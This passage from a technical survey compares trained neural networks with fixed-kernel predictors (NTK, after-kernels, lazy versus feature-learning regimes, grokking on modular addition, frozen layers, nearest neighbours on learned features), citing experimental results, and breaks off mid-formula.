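Vyas and colleagues compared a convolutional network with two kernel machines. One used the network's infinite-width NTK, and the other used its empirical NTK, the tangent kernel of the actual finite network at its random starting weights. They scaled the network so that all three predictors would become identical at infinite width, and trained them with the same optimiser and settings. Any difference therefore comes from the network's finite width, which lets its features change. The task was to tell dogs from horses in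 CIFAR-5m, whose synthetic images provided the hundreds of thousands of examples needed for a learning curve. Using only two classes kept the kernel computations manageable.

| Predictor | Scaling exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK at the start of training | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

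To cut the error to a tenth, the network would need about 1,800 times as much data and the infinite-width kernel about 50,000 times as much.

Even the kernels do far better than smoothness alone would suggest. According to the earlier calculation, halving the squared error at an intrinsic dimension of 26 would take about 16,000 times as much data. The comparison is rough, since classification error can fall faster than squared error and telling dogs from horses is only part of CIFAR-10. Still, it suggests that photographs have structure beyond smoothness, and that a fixed convolutional kernel can use some of it and a trained network can use more.

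The network kept its lead under all five of these changes to its training. Its exponent was 0.333 with a learning rate three times higher and 0.262 with one ten times lower. It was 0.294 when each step used all the data, 0.310 without momentum (a technique that carries over part of the previous step) and 0.292 when training ran to the end instead of stopping at the best moment. The infinite-width kernel's exponent was 0.219 when training ran to the end and 0.213 in the other cases.

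Width had a less obvious effect. Networks of width 16 and 1,024 had nearly the same exponents, 0.276 and 0.279. But an infinitely wide network provably behaves like its kernel, so beyond some width a larger network has to get worse. Vyas and colleagues observed this decline with 4,000 training examples, where accuracy first improved with width and then fell back towards the kernel's. The decline was stronger on a second task, deciding whether a house-number digit is odd or even, with 1,000 examples and widths up to 4,096. The theory applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is nearly always much smaller.

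Vyas and colleagues studied the source of the network's lead using the after-kernel, the tangent kernel of the network after training. They trained a network on $m$ examples, extracted its after-kernel and fitted a kernel machine with that kernel to $n$ examples. When $m$ and $n$ were equal, the kernel machine matched the network's accuracy, even if the $n$ examples were new. So on this task, the change in the kernel during training is enough to account for the network's advantage over its starting kernel.

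With $n$ held at 500, the after-kernel kept improving as $m$ grew to about a million. Vyas and colleagues also froze the after-kernels of networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 examples and measured how quickly each one's error fell with more data. The exponents were 0.103 and 0.097, even lower than the untrained kernel's. At an exponent of 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many examples. The frozen kernel already reflects what its network learned, and further examples add little unless the kernel can change.

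Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, found a similar gap in how quickly loss falls with more computation. They trained networks to tell living things from objects in CIFAR-5m, and compared them with linearised versions of the same networks, which keep the tangent kernel of the starting weights. The best loss of the linearised versions fell in proportion to the amount of computation raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss would take about a million times the computation. The loss of the ordinary networks fell substantially faster, and their tangent kernels kept changing throughout training.

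These measurements come from convolutional networks on small, mostly synthetic images with two classes, and Vyas and colleagues do not claim that every data set behaves this way.

### Tasks and kernels that reverse the order

A fixed kernel can also beat the network it comes from. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) ordered the eigenfunctions of a ResNet-18's starting kernel from easiest to hardest to learn, and labelled each CIFAR-10 image by the sign of the 400th. The linearised network, which keeps the starting kernel, predicted 92.8% of new labels correctly, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 57.8% for a linearised model with its after-kernel.

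The network adapted its similarity measure to the training labels within a few passes through the data. This helped it fit the labels quickly, but the new measure generalised worse than the original.

On real labels, however, adapting the kernel usually helps. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained networks to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, adapting the kernel greatly improved the accuracy of some networks, mostly with larger training sets. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) reports that, on two CIFAR-10 classes, the fixed kernel does better over a narrow range of small training set sizes because the feature-learning model overfits.

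No contest of this kind can prove that a fixed kernel must lose. Vyas and colleagues compared the network only with its own tangent kernel, and they grant that some other kernel may do better. For any single task, a perfect kernel certainly exists. Let $f^*(x)$ be the correct label of $x$, written as 1 or −1, and define

$$K(x,z)=f^*(x)\,f^*(z).$$

Suppose a kernel is defined from the correct labels, so that two inputs have a similarity of 1 if their labels agree and −1 if they differ. A kernel machine using it classifies everything correctly after one example, but writing down this kernel requires already knowing every correct label. The proofs in the previous section avoid this problem by considering many possible targets at once, whereas CIFAR-10 has only one set of correct labels.

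The contests compare trained networks only with the fixed kernels people have devised so far, and the gap has shrunk. The best fixed kernel's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 67% in early 2019 to 91.2% in 2023, mostly through better architectures and more augmented data. A better fixed kernel could narrow the gap further, but several years of deliberate effort have not produced one that matches a trained network on CIFAR-10 when both use the best known techniques.

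### Proteins, molecules and tables of measurements

Fixed kernels have done better on some scientific data. Adlam and colleagues predicted how well variants of a virus's shell protein would work, a problem that arises in gene therapy. They used a kernel derived from a convolutional network that reads the protein as a sequence. The benchmark splits the data into training and test sets in six ways. The kernel beat the best earlier result on three splits, in one case with a correlation of 0.64 against 0.48, and fell slightly short on the other three.

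On a set of about 400,000 molecules, a kernel derived from a graph network predicted biological activity with an average precision of 0.265. Two standard graph networks scored 0.202 and 0.227, and the best network at the time scored 0.301. The kernel's similarity measure came from an architecture that people had designed for graphs.

Tables of mixed measurements, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and diagnosis codes, have no such layout to build in, but their columns already carry meaning, so a network may have less to discover. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and colleagues, 2020) tested the fully connected NTK on a large collection of small tables. The NTK did slightly better than random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and also better than the corresponding finite networks.

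Networks have often lost to ensembles of decision trees on larger tables too. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared the two on 45 data sets. On tables of about 10,000 rows, the trees did better even after extensive tuning of the networks. The networks did better once the data had been rotated, which replaces each column with a mixture of all of them. Trees do well because they treat each column separately and can ignore the irrelevant ones, and rotation removes this advantage.

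Tree methods learn their measure of similarity from the labels, so their wins over neural networks do not count as wins for fixed similarity. A decision tree uses the labels to choose its splits, and it treats two rows as similar if they end up in the same leaf. A random forest predicts with a weighted average of training labels, where the weights depend on how often each training row shares a leaf with the new row. This is a local average, but the forest has learned which columns matter and where the important thresholds lie. It does not build new features in layers.

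Networks had largely caught up with boosted trees by 2025. Nick Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena, a benchmark, that year with 51 data sets. Boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, were still among the strong contenders, but networks matched them when given enough time for tuning and ensembling. On smaller tables, the best results came from models already trained on many other tables. One of these is TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. It learns from millions of synthetic tables, then takes a new table's training rows as input and predicts the missing labels by comparing rows. TabPFN learns how to compare rows during training, and that method stays fixed when it is applied to a new table.

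Nearest neighbours on the raw columns did much worse than all of these methods and finished near the bottom of TabArena. ModernNCA did much better. It also predicts by averaging the labels of nearby rows, but it first trains a network to place rows with the same label close together.

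## Experiments that turn representation learning up or down

Experiments that compare networks with kernel machines often change more than whether the predictor learns features. A more controlled experiment keeps the architecture, data and labels fixed and changes only how far the network's features move during training.

### Output scale, initial weights, width and learning rate

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, multiplied a network's output by a constant $\alpha$ before training it as usual. If the network's output starts at zero and has to reach about 1, then with $\alpha=1{,}000$ the unscaled output only has to change by 0.001, which requires only tiny changes to the weights. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights, which is a kernel machine with the starting tangent kernel. Chizat and colleagues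 proved that this happens to almost any model trained by gradient descent, whether or not it is a neural network.

They also give a number that predicts the regime for the squared loss. Write $h(w_0)$ for the model's starting output, $y^*$ for the target, and $Dh$ and $D^2h$ for the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Training is lazy if

$$\kappa=\|h(w_0)-y^*\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2}$$

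is much smaller than 1. The number is small when the output has a short way to go, or when it responds strongly to the weights compared with how fast that response changes. For the three-parameter model with inputs of variance 1, $\kappa$ comes to $2/u^2$. This is 0.02 for the run that started at $u=10$ and kept its kernel, and 200 for the run that started at $u=0.1$ and changed it.

Larger initial weights have the same effect as a larger $\alpha$. Doubling every initial weight in a two-layer ReLU network without thresholds quadruples its output, because the output scales with the weights of both layers. Larger weights make training lazy as long as the initial output stays small, which experimenters can ensure by subtracting it from the network's output.

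Under the scaling that NTK theory assumes, a wider network can change its output with a smaller change in each hidden unit. The network sums the contributions of $m$ hidden units and multiplies the sum by $1/\sqrt m$. If every contribution shifts by $\delta$ in the helpful direction, the output changes by $m\delta/\sqrt m=\sqrt m\,\delta$. Changing the output by 1 therefore takes a shift of only $1/\sqrt m$ per unit, or 0.01 with 10,000 units, and this shift approaches zero as the network widens. If the multiplier is $1/m$ instead, each contribution has to shift by 1 at any width, so the features keep changing even in very wide networks.

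Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified such choices for networks of any depth, covering every way of scaling the weights, initial values and learning rate by powers of the width. If training neither diverges nor stalls, the infinitely wide network either learns features or behaves as a kernel machine, but not both. The default settings lead to a kernel machine, because the learning rate must be inversely proportional to the width to keep training stable. Yang and Hu's alternative, the maximal update parametrisation, lets every layer change as much as possible without making training diverge. Infinitely wide networks can therefore learn features, but not under the scaling that Vyas and colleagues used when they saw accuracy fall back towards the kernel's.

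The learning rate can also move a wide network out of the kernel regime. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked this out for a network with one hidden layer of $n$ linear units and one training example, with input 1 and label 0. Let $f_t$ be the output after $t$ steps, $\lambda_t$ the tangent kernel (here a single number) and $\eta$ the learning rate. Then

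$$f_{t+1}=\Bigl(1-\eta\lambda_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{n}\Bigr)f_t,\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\frac{\eta f_t^2}{n}\,(\eta\lambda_t-4).$$

In an example with $n=1{,}000$, the output starts at 1 and the kernel at 2. With $\eta=0.5$, the output drops almost to zero in one step and the kernel changes by less than 0.1%. With $\eta=1.5$, each step overshoots, and the output grows to about 19 in absolute value within five steps. By then $f_t^2/n$ is no longer negligible, so the kernel shrinks until the steps stop overshooting. The output settles at zero, with the kernel at about 0.12. Above $\eta=2$, training diverges.

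Lewkowycz and colleagues call the middle range of learning rates the catapult phase. It runs from $2/\lambda_0$ to $4/\lambda_0$ in the small model, where $\lambda_0$ is the largest eigenvalue of the starting kernel, and extends to roughly $12/\lambda_0$ in the ReLU networks they tested. A standard image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was most accurate within this range. Because the small model has a single input, its kernel can only change in size, so it shows how a network leaves the kernel regime but not what the network learns afterwards.

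### Convolutional networks gain and fully connected ones often lose

Chizat and colleagues increased $\alpha$ from 1 to $10^7$ on VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell until it levelled off. They then widened VGG-11 and a ResNet, and trained each in both regimes. VGG-11 reached 89.7% in the feature-learning regime and 61.7% in the kernel regime, while the ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%.

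These gaps overstate the value of learned features, because the lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of the training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues traced this to a poorly conditioned kernel, which makes gradient descent extremely slow. The best kernel in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* did not have this problem and reached 77.4% test accuracy.

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied $\alpha$ over 11 orders of magnitude and trained networks of several widths $h$ until they fitted 10,000 images in two classes. The test errors for all widths followed the same curve when plotted against $\alpha\sqrt h$. This agrees with the calculation above, since each unit has to shift by about $1/(\alpha\sqrt h)$. Which end of the curve had the lower test error depended on the architecture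 and the data.

| Network | Images | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 photographs | Feature learning |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | A narrow range in between |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten digits, handwritten letters | Kernel |
| Fully connected | Digits reduced to 10 numbers each | Feature learning, by a little |

The convolutional network's advantage from feature learning also grows with data. In a related experiment on handwritten digits that Geiger and colleagues describe, a convolutional network's error fell with the number of training examples $n$ as $n^{-1/2}$ in the feature-learning regime and as $n^{-1/3}$ in the kernel regime. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data with feature learning and eight times as much in the kernel regime.

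Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for the fully connected case in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*. In the feature-learning regime, a network with small initial weights or weight decay ends up with a limited number of distinct hidden units, at most about one per training example. Each ReLU unit puts a crease in the prediction, so the prediction has sharp creases in a few places. In the kernel regime, the units stay spread over all directions and their creases combine into a smooth surface.

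The cost is clearest when the target is the same everywhere. For a network with one hidden layer and inputs on a sphere in $d$-dimensional space, Petrini and colleagues derived how fast the squared error falls on a constant or very smooth target. The scaling exponents are

$$\beta_{\text{kernel}}=2+\frac{2}{d-1},\qquad \beta_{\text{feature}}=1+\frac{3}{d-1}.$$

With $d=5$, the exponents are 2.5 in the kernel regime and 1.75 in the feature-learning regime, so ten times as much data cuts the error by factors of about 316 and 56, respectively. On rough targets the two exponents are equal. The derivation is heuristic, but simulations matched it.

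Image labels are not constant, but they hardly change when a picture is slightly stretched or bent. Petrini and colleagues deformed test images so that pixels moved by one position on average, and compared the change in the network's output with the change caused by random noise of the same size. On all three image data sets, fully connected networks in the kernel regime reacted less to the deformations, relative to noise, than networks that learned features. The feature-learning networks did learn to ignore pixels at the edge of the picture, which was useful, but this did not make up for the loss of smoothness.

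The explanation is incomplete for convolutional networks. Petrini and colleagues point out that the best architectures often have no pooling and are not stable to deformations before training. This counts against the idea that learning sparse features does no harm because filters and pooling provide smoothness from the start. Feature learning makes these networks more stable, whereas it makes fully connected ones less stable, and nobody had explained why.

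### Too much feature learning

Networks can also be trained between the two regimes. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* trained a VGG network and three ResNets on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset at many output scales and learning rates, each time to at least 99% training accuracy. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate scale for every network. In one case, tuning only the learning rate at the default scale gave 53.57% test accuracy, while shrinking the output scale to a sixteenth of the default gave 59.76%. Shrinking it further lowered accuracy.

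Finding the right scale helped more on data of higher intrinsic dimension. The experiment followed the method of Pope and colleagues, using generated pictures of ten kinds of dog with 32, 64 or 128 varying directions. The best amount of feature learning depended on the data and was never at either extreme, so maximising or avoiding it across the board would not have worked best.

The paper explains the peak with a two-layer ReLU network that separates two noisy clusters. When the initial weights are small, the hidden units first turn towards directions set by the training examples, while the output barely grows. The output then grows while those directions barely change. Very small initial weights make the units align too closely with these directions, and large initial weights let the network overfit. The proof assumes that training examples point in roughly the same direction if they share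 a class and in opposite directions if they don't, but photographs don't meet this assumption. The proof therefore shows that such a trade-off can arise, but not that it causes the peak on CIFAR-100.

### Measuring change in the features and usefulness of the features

To show that feature learning caused an improvement, one has to measure it. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (also titled *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*), argue that the usual measures record how much the features change, not how much the change helps. They measure the benefit as the error of a kernel machine with the network's NTK minus the network's own error, and call this the feature-learning gap. On staircase functions, the gap opens at about 1,000 training examples and then grows to orders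 of magnitude. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the two errors stay close until about 10,000 examples.

Their test trains the same network twice, once on true labels and once on shuffled labels. Nothing learned from shuffled labels can help on new examples, so a measure of useful feature learning should be lower for the shuffled-label run. One common measure is the distance between the tangent kernels before and after training. This distance did not distinguish the two runs for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It did on staircase functions once there were about 3,000 examples, but rescaling the network's output removed the difference and left the test error almost unchanged.

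A measure based on the last hidden layer did no better. It counts how many of the layer's main patterns are needed to reproduce 95% of the network's output, and a low count is supposed to indicate strong feature learning. The counts were similar for true and shuffled labels on both CIFAR-10 and staircase functions.

These results support Belkin's remark that a kernel can change during training without useful learning. They do not show that learned features are useless, since the gap is large on staircase functions. But the gap, like the learning curves of Vyas and colleagues, compares a network only with its own NTK.

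### Modular addition, where averaging always fails

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The task is to predict $a+b$ modulo $p$ from two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$. The labels have no noise, and there are only $p^2$ possible inputs, or 12,769 for the common choice $p=113$.

The usual encoding represents each number by a one-hot vector, a list of $p$ entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the number's position. An input is the vector for $a$ followed by the vector for $b$. Two different pairs are then $\sqrt2$ apart if they share a number in the same position and 2 apart otherwise, so the nearest neighbours of (2, 3) are pairs like (2, 4) and (7, 3). Changing only one of the numbers always changes the sum, so these neighbours all have the wrong label. One-nearest-neighbour prediction therefore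 has zero accuracy on unseen pairs, as long as each of them shares a number in the same position with some training pair.

Averaging over more neighbours doesn't help. Suppose the training set contains every pair except $(a,b)$, and that pairs at distance $\sqrt2$ from it get a weight $w_1$ and pairs at distance 2 get a smaller weight $w_2$. The correct answer is the label of $p-1$ training pairs, all at distance 2, for a total weight of $(p-1)w_2$. Each wrong answer is the label of $p$ training pairs, two of them at distance $\sqrt2$, for a total of $2w_1+(p-2)w_2$. Each wrong answer's total is larger by $2w_1-w_2$, so the correct answer ranks last of all 113. This holds for any average that gives closer examples more weight, including wiNN.

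Such a rule is still consistent on this task, but only trivially, because a large enough random sample contains every pair and the rule can look up the answers. It gets unseen pairs right only by luck, even though its error goes to zero in the limit.

Trained networks do learn to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, on pairs with $p=113$. It learned to answer unseen pairs after training on 30% of the table, but not after training on 10% or 20%. The network turns each number into a position on a circle, using values such as $\cos(2\pi ka/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi ka/p)$ for a few whole numbers $k$. It then combines them with the identity

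$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b)}{p}=\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{p}\cos\frac{2\pi kb}{p}-\sin\frac{2\pi ka}{p}\sin\frac{2\pi kb}{p}.$$

The left side is the same for every pair with the same sum, such as (2, 3) and (1, 4). These pairs were as far apart as the encoding allows, and they are now similar in the way the task requires.

Kernel machines have an advantage over averages because their coefficients can be negative, but they fail too. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that if a kernel method treats all numbers alike, so that renaming them makes no difference, it needs at least a constant fraction of all pairs to generalise. The NTK of a fully connected network with one-hot inputs is such a kernel. Its limits can be shown by a counting argument like the one for cubic functions. Each possible answer corresponds to a function that is 1 on pairs with that sum and 0 elsewhere,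 minus its average. Across all renamings of the numbers, these functions spread equally over a space of $(p-1)^2$ dimensions, so a kernel machine trained on $n$ pairs can capture on average at most a share $n/(p-1)^2$ of them.

For $p=113$ and 30% of the pairs, that share is 30.5%. Memorising the training pairs and guessing the average everywhere else would capture 30.0%, so in squared error the kernel machine learns almost nothing about unseen pairs. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that suitably regularised two-layer networks can classify well with on the order of $p^{5/3}$ training pairs, up to logarithmic factors. The fraction of the table these networks need therefore shrinks as $p^{-1/3}$, while the fraction the kernel machine needs does not shrink.

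Someone who knows the rule can avoid the bound by writing down a fixed kernel that compares pairs by their sums, so modular addition doesn't require a network. But the raw encoding doesn't show which inputs are alike, so the similarity measure has to come from either a person or the training data.

### Grokking

Networks trained on modular addition often fit every training pair early, score close to zero on unseen pairs for a long time, and then become nearly perfect on them. Alethea Power and colleagues described this effect in 2022 and called it grokking. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, it occurred when the network trained on between 30% and 50% of all possible pairs. With 60% or more, the network generalised at once.

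Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that the network starts in the kernel regime and leaves it late. It first fits the training data with its starting features, which suit the task badly, and learns better ones only after the training error is low. On this account, generalisation is delayed only if the starting kernel matches the labels poorly, the network starts in the kernel regime, and the data set is large enough for the network to generalise but not so large that the test error falls along with the training error.

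Modular addition fits the first condition well, since the bound above implies that the starting kernel is nearly useless. Mohamadi and colleagues also measured the tangent kernel of two-layer networks during training. It hardly changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, then changed drastically. Reducing the initial weights, which moves the network towards the feature-learning regime, shortened the delay between fitting and generalising and eventually removed it.

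Once a network fits its training data, something must keep its weights changing, and weight decay can do this. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes two phases of training. The network first converges quickly to the kernel solution, then drifts slowly among the many sets of weights that fit the data equally well, towards smaller weights and the solution typical of the feature-learning regime. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the causal role of weight size in the delay before generalisation is still unclear, and reports that raising the effective learning rate can trigger grokking on demand.

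Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) studied the features during the delay in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer at $p=31$, having decided before the runs to study updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout that period, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of the hidden units' variation that depends only on $a+b$ rose from about 2% to 12%.

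A new output layer, fitted to the hidden features at each point in training using only the training pairs, reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. The useful features therefore formed before the network's output layer learned to use them. The training method moves the weights a fixed distance at every step, however small the gradient, so these networks were less likely than most to stop changing once they had fitted the training data.

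The strongest evidence against the account comes from transformers. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, re-examined the use of the output scale $\alpha$ to control laziness. With squared loss and plain gradient descent, the gradient grows as $\alpha^2$, so Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to keep the steps comparable. But transformers usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its own recent size, which already cancels most of the effect of $\alpha$ on step size. Dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ then makes the steps 100 times smaller at $\alpha=10$ and weakens weight decay by the same factor.

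Singh and colleagues showed that this correction can produce the expected result by itself. With the corrected learning rate, networks with a larger $\alpha$ generalised later, as the account predicts. With the learning rate held at 0.001, the order reversed. They also found that the transformer's features changed continuously from the beginning of training. Every variant they made by moving a normalisation step ended with periodic features, and the variants differed only in how soon these appeared.

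The explanation of grokking in two-layer networks may need revising too. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes grokking as three stages, in which weight decay gradually removes unhelpful frequencies from a noisy periodic representation. If the network has that representation before it generalises, the delay comes partly from cleaning up features, not only from starting to learn them. Delayed generalisation also occurs in models that cannot learn features, such as ridge regression, for which *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026) cites a proof.

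A late switch of regime is thus one cause of grokking. This explanation is well supported for two-layer networks that start with large weights but doubtful for transformers trained in the usual way, although Singh and colleagues limit their conclusion to modular addition with adaptive optimisers. The dispute is about when the features change, so it does not affect the proof that kernels with the raw encoding need a fixed fraction of the table as training data.

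### Frozen random layers

Another way to turn representation learning down is to leave some layers at their random starting values and train the rest. The result depends heavily on which layers are trained. If only the last layer is trained, the model is a kernel machine with random features. Chizat and colleagues quote 84.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a method of this type, well above their own lazy networks and within seven points of their normally trained ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 can therefore stay fairly high when every layer but the last is frozen, provided that the random features are suited to the spatial layout of images.

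Freezing does more harm on harder image tasks. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Jonathan Frankle, David Schwab and Ari Morcos (2020) froze every weight of a ResNet except the numbers that rescale and shift each filter's output. Very deep versions reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the correct class was among the network's five best guesses only 32% of the time.

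Even these networks learned some features, because rescaling can switch a random filter off or make it dominate. Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper (2023), in *Rethinking 1x1 Convolutions*, froze only the filters that combine neighbouring pixels and trained the layers that mix channels at each position. Some networks were more accurate this way than with all weights trained. Mixtures of enough random filters can reproduce any filter of the same size, so the networks could still learn their representation through the mixing layers.

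In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas (2024) froze all the inner layers of transformers and trained only the layers that turn symbols into vectors and vectors back into symbols. These networks solved modular addition, decimal addition, checking that brackets match, and looking up an item mentioned earlier in the input. They also produced some coherent text, but needed to be much wider than fully trained transformers to predict text equally well. The success on modular addition does not contradict the bound on kernels, because training can choose the vector for each number, and the frozen layers only have to combine these vectors.

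Yihe Dong, Lorenzo Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, froze separate parts of the transformer. Attention determines which earlier symbols matter by comparing vectors called queries and keys, which are computed for each symbol. When the query and key weights were frozen at random values, the networks still learned to copy patterns from earlier in the text and were competitive at predicting language. When the attention pattern was random and ignored the input, the networks could still memorise facts but failed at tasks that require finding something in the text. Those tasks therefore need attention that depends on the input, but the rule for comparing symbols need not be fully learned.

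Freezing is most damaging when the purpose of training is to produce a representation for use elsewhere. Word2Vec, introduced in 2013, trains a small network to predict words from their neighbours and then keeps the word vectors for other uses. Yang and Hu computed its infinitely wide version in both regimes. In the kernel regime, the vectors for American cities and states stayed essentially random, so nothing learned in training carried over. In the feature-learning regime, the cities and states separated into two groups, and the network beat the kernel version on analogy questions such as "what is to a queen as a man is to a woman?". The feature-learning version also did better at recognising handwritten characters from a few examples, where the network has to adapt what it learned on other characters.

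## Experiments that give learned representations to simple predictors

Researchers can also give a trained network's features to a predictor that learns no features of its own. If a nearest-neighbour rule does badly on raw inputs and well on a network's features, the difference can't come from the predictor, which is the same in both cases.

### Nearest neighbours on ImageNet

The best-known test of this kind uses ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs and a further 50,000 for validation. *Growing to See* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A network with frozen weights turns every training photograph into a list of numbers, its feature vector. For a new photograph, the rule finds the $k$ training photographs whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity $s_i$ to the new one, with $k$ between 10 and 200. Each neighbour votes for its own class $c$, and the class with the highest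 score wins:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}e^{s_i/0.07}.$$

A neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 has about four times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.7. Like wiNN, this rule is a kernel smoother, but its weights stay finite, so it does not have to fit every training label.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter network from Meta without labels, largely to produce matching features for different crops of the same picture. The nearest-neighbour rule, applied to its features, classified 84.6% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, and a linear classifier trained on the same features reached 87.2%. Both figures come from a shortened training run.

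Siméoni and colleagues drew most of their training pictures from a pool of 17 billion Instagram images, but they selected some for their resemblance to existing research data sets, and one training batch in ten contained only ImageNet photographs. When they trained on the unselected pool instead, nearest neighbours scored 80.1%, so about four points of the original score came from choosing pictures that suited the task.

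Few scores have been published for nearest neighbours on ImageNet's raw pixels, but the method does poorly on smaller data sets. Lecture notes for Stanford's computer vision course give 35.4% accuracy for the one-nearest-neighbour rule on CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and a higher intrinsic dimension, so the rule would almost certainly do much worse there. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) reports that even minor noise often makes the search for neighbours in pixel space fail.

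A learned similarity measure can help even when it is very simple. *Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks* (2016) tried to identify individual whales from cropped photographs. One-nearest-neighbour classification was 21% accurate on raw pixels and 24% accurate on images compressed without using the labels. Adding a linear transformation fitted to the labels raised accuracy to 57%. The scores are all multiples of 1/124, which suggests a small validation set, but the jump from 24% to 57% is too large to be chance.

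Voting among nearest neighbours has become more accurate on ImageNet as features have improved. In 2018, *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* reported 46.5% accuracy with a ResNet-50 trained without labels. In 2022, *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification* reported 79.8%. But not every learned representation makes distances meaningful. Features from Split-brain, another method that trains without labels, gave 8.9% in the 2018 paper's comparison.

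A linear classifier is usually slightly more accurate than nearest neighbours. On features from a network trained with ImageNet's labels, *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (2021) reported 72.65% accuracy for nearest neighbours and 76.01% for the linear classifier. Combining the two gave up to 76.52%. *ResMem* (2023) used neighbours to correct the predictions of finished networks, which raised accuracy from 60.2% to 61.2% on the smallest network tested and from 74.7% to 75.1% on the largest. Individual training examples therefore contain a little information that the final layer misses.

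Shekkizhar and Ortega (2020), in *DeepNNK*, replaced the final layer with an average that interpolates. Their method weights each new input's neighbours in feature space, using the non-negative weights that best reconstruct the input. Suppose two neighbours have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the new input. If their similarity to each other is 0.95, the farther one gets a weight of zero because it adds nothing new. If it is 0.7, the weights are two thirds and one third. Shekkizhar and Ortega report no loss in accuracy compared with the usual final layer, and gains where the network had overfitted. Their rule isn't consistent when labels are noisy, because it approaches the one-nearest-neighbour rule as data increases.

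They credit Belkin, Hsu and Mitra's paper on wiNN with the idea that networks interpolate in a transformed space. So that paper, which Mitra co-authored, already contained a version of the argument in which averaging comes after a learned transformation.

### Kernel machines that use a trained network's similarity

In 2020, Stanislav Fort and colleagues reported that the evolving tangent kernel performs as well as the fully trained network after 15% to 45% of the training time. Vyas and colleagues later found that a kernel machine with a network's after-kernel (its tangent kernel at the end of training) matched the network. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) cites five studies in which the after-kernel often matches or beats its network.

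The tangent kernel tends to settle late in training, and from then on the network changes as a kernel machine would. Further training therefore adds a correction to the network's output, which is a kernel machine fitted to the network's remaining errors. Earlier studies found that fitting the kernel machine directly to the labels, with a suitable penalty and without the network's output, gives about the same predictions. Schwab and colleagues found this simpler version consistently better than adding the correction to the network's output.

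If the kernel does the work, one could train the kernel directly. Schwab and colleagues adjust a network's parameters to make its tangent kernel generalise, without ever training the network's own output. For this they need to estimate the test error from training data alone, and they use an estimator that Jacot and colleagues published in 2020. It is equivalent to

$$\text{estimated test error}=\frac{\text{training error}}{(1-m/n)^2},\qquad m=\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+z},$$

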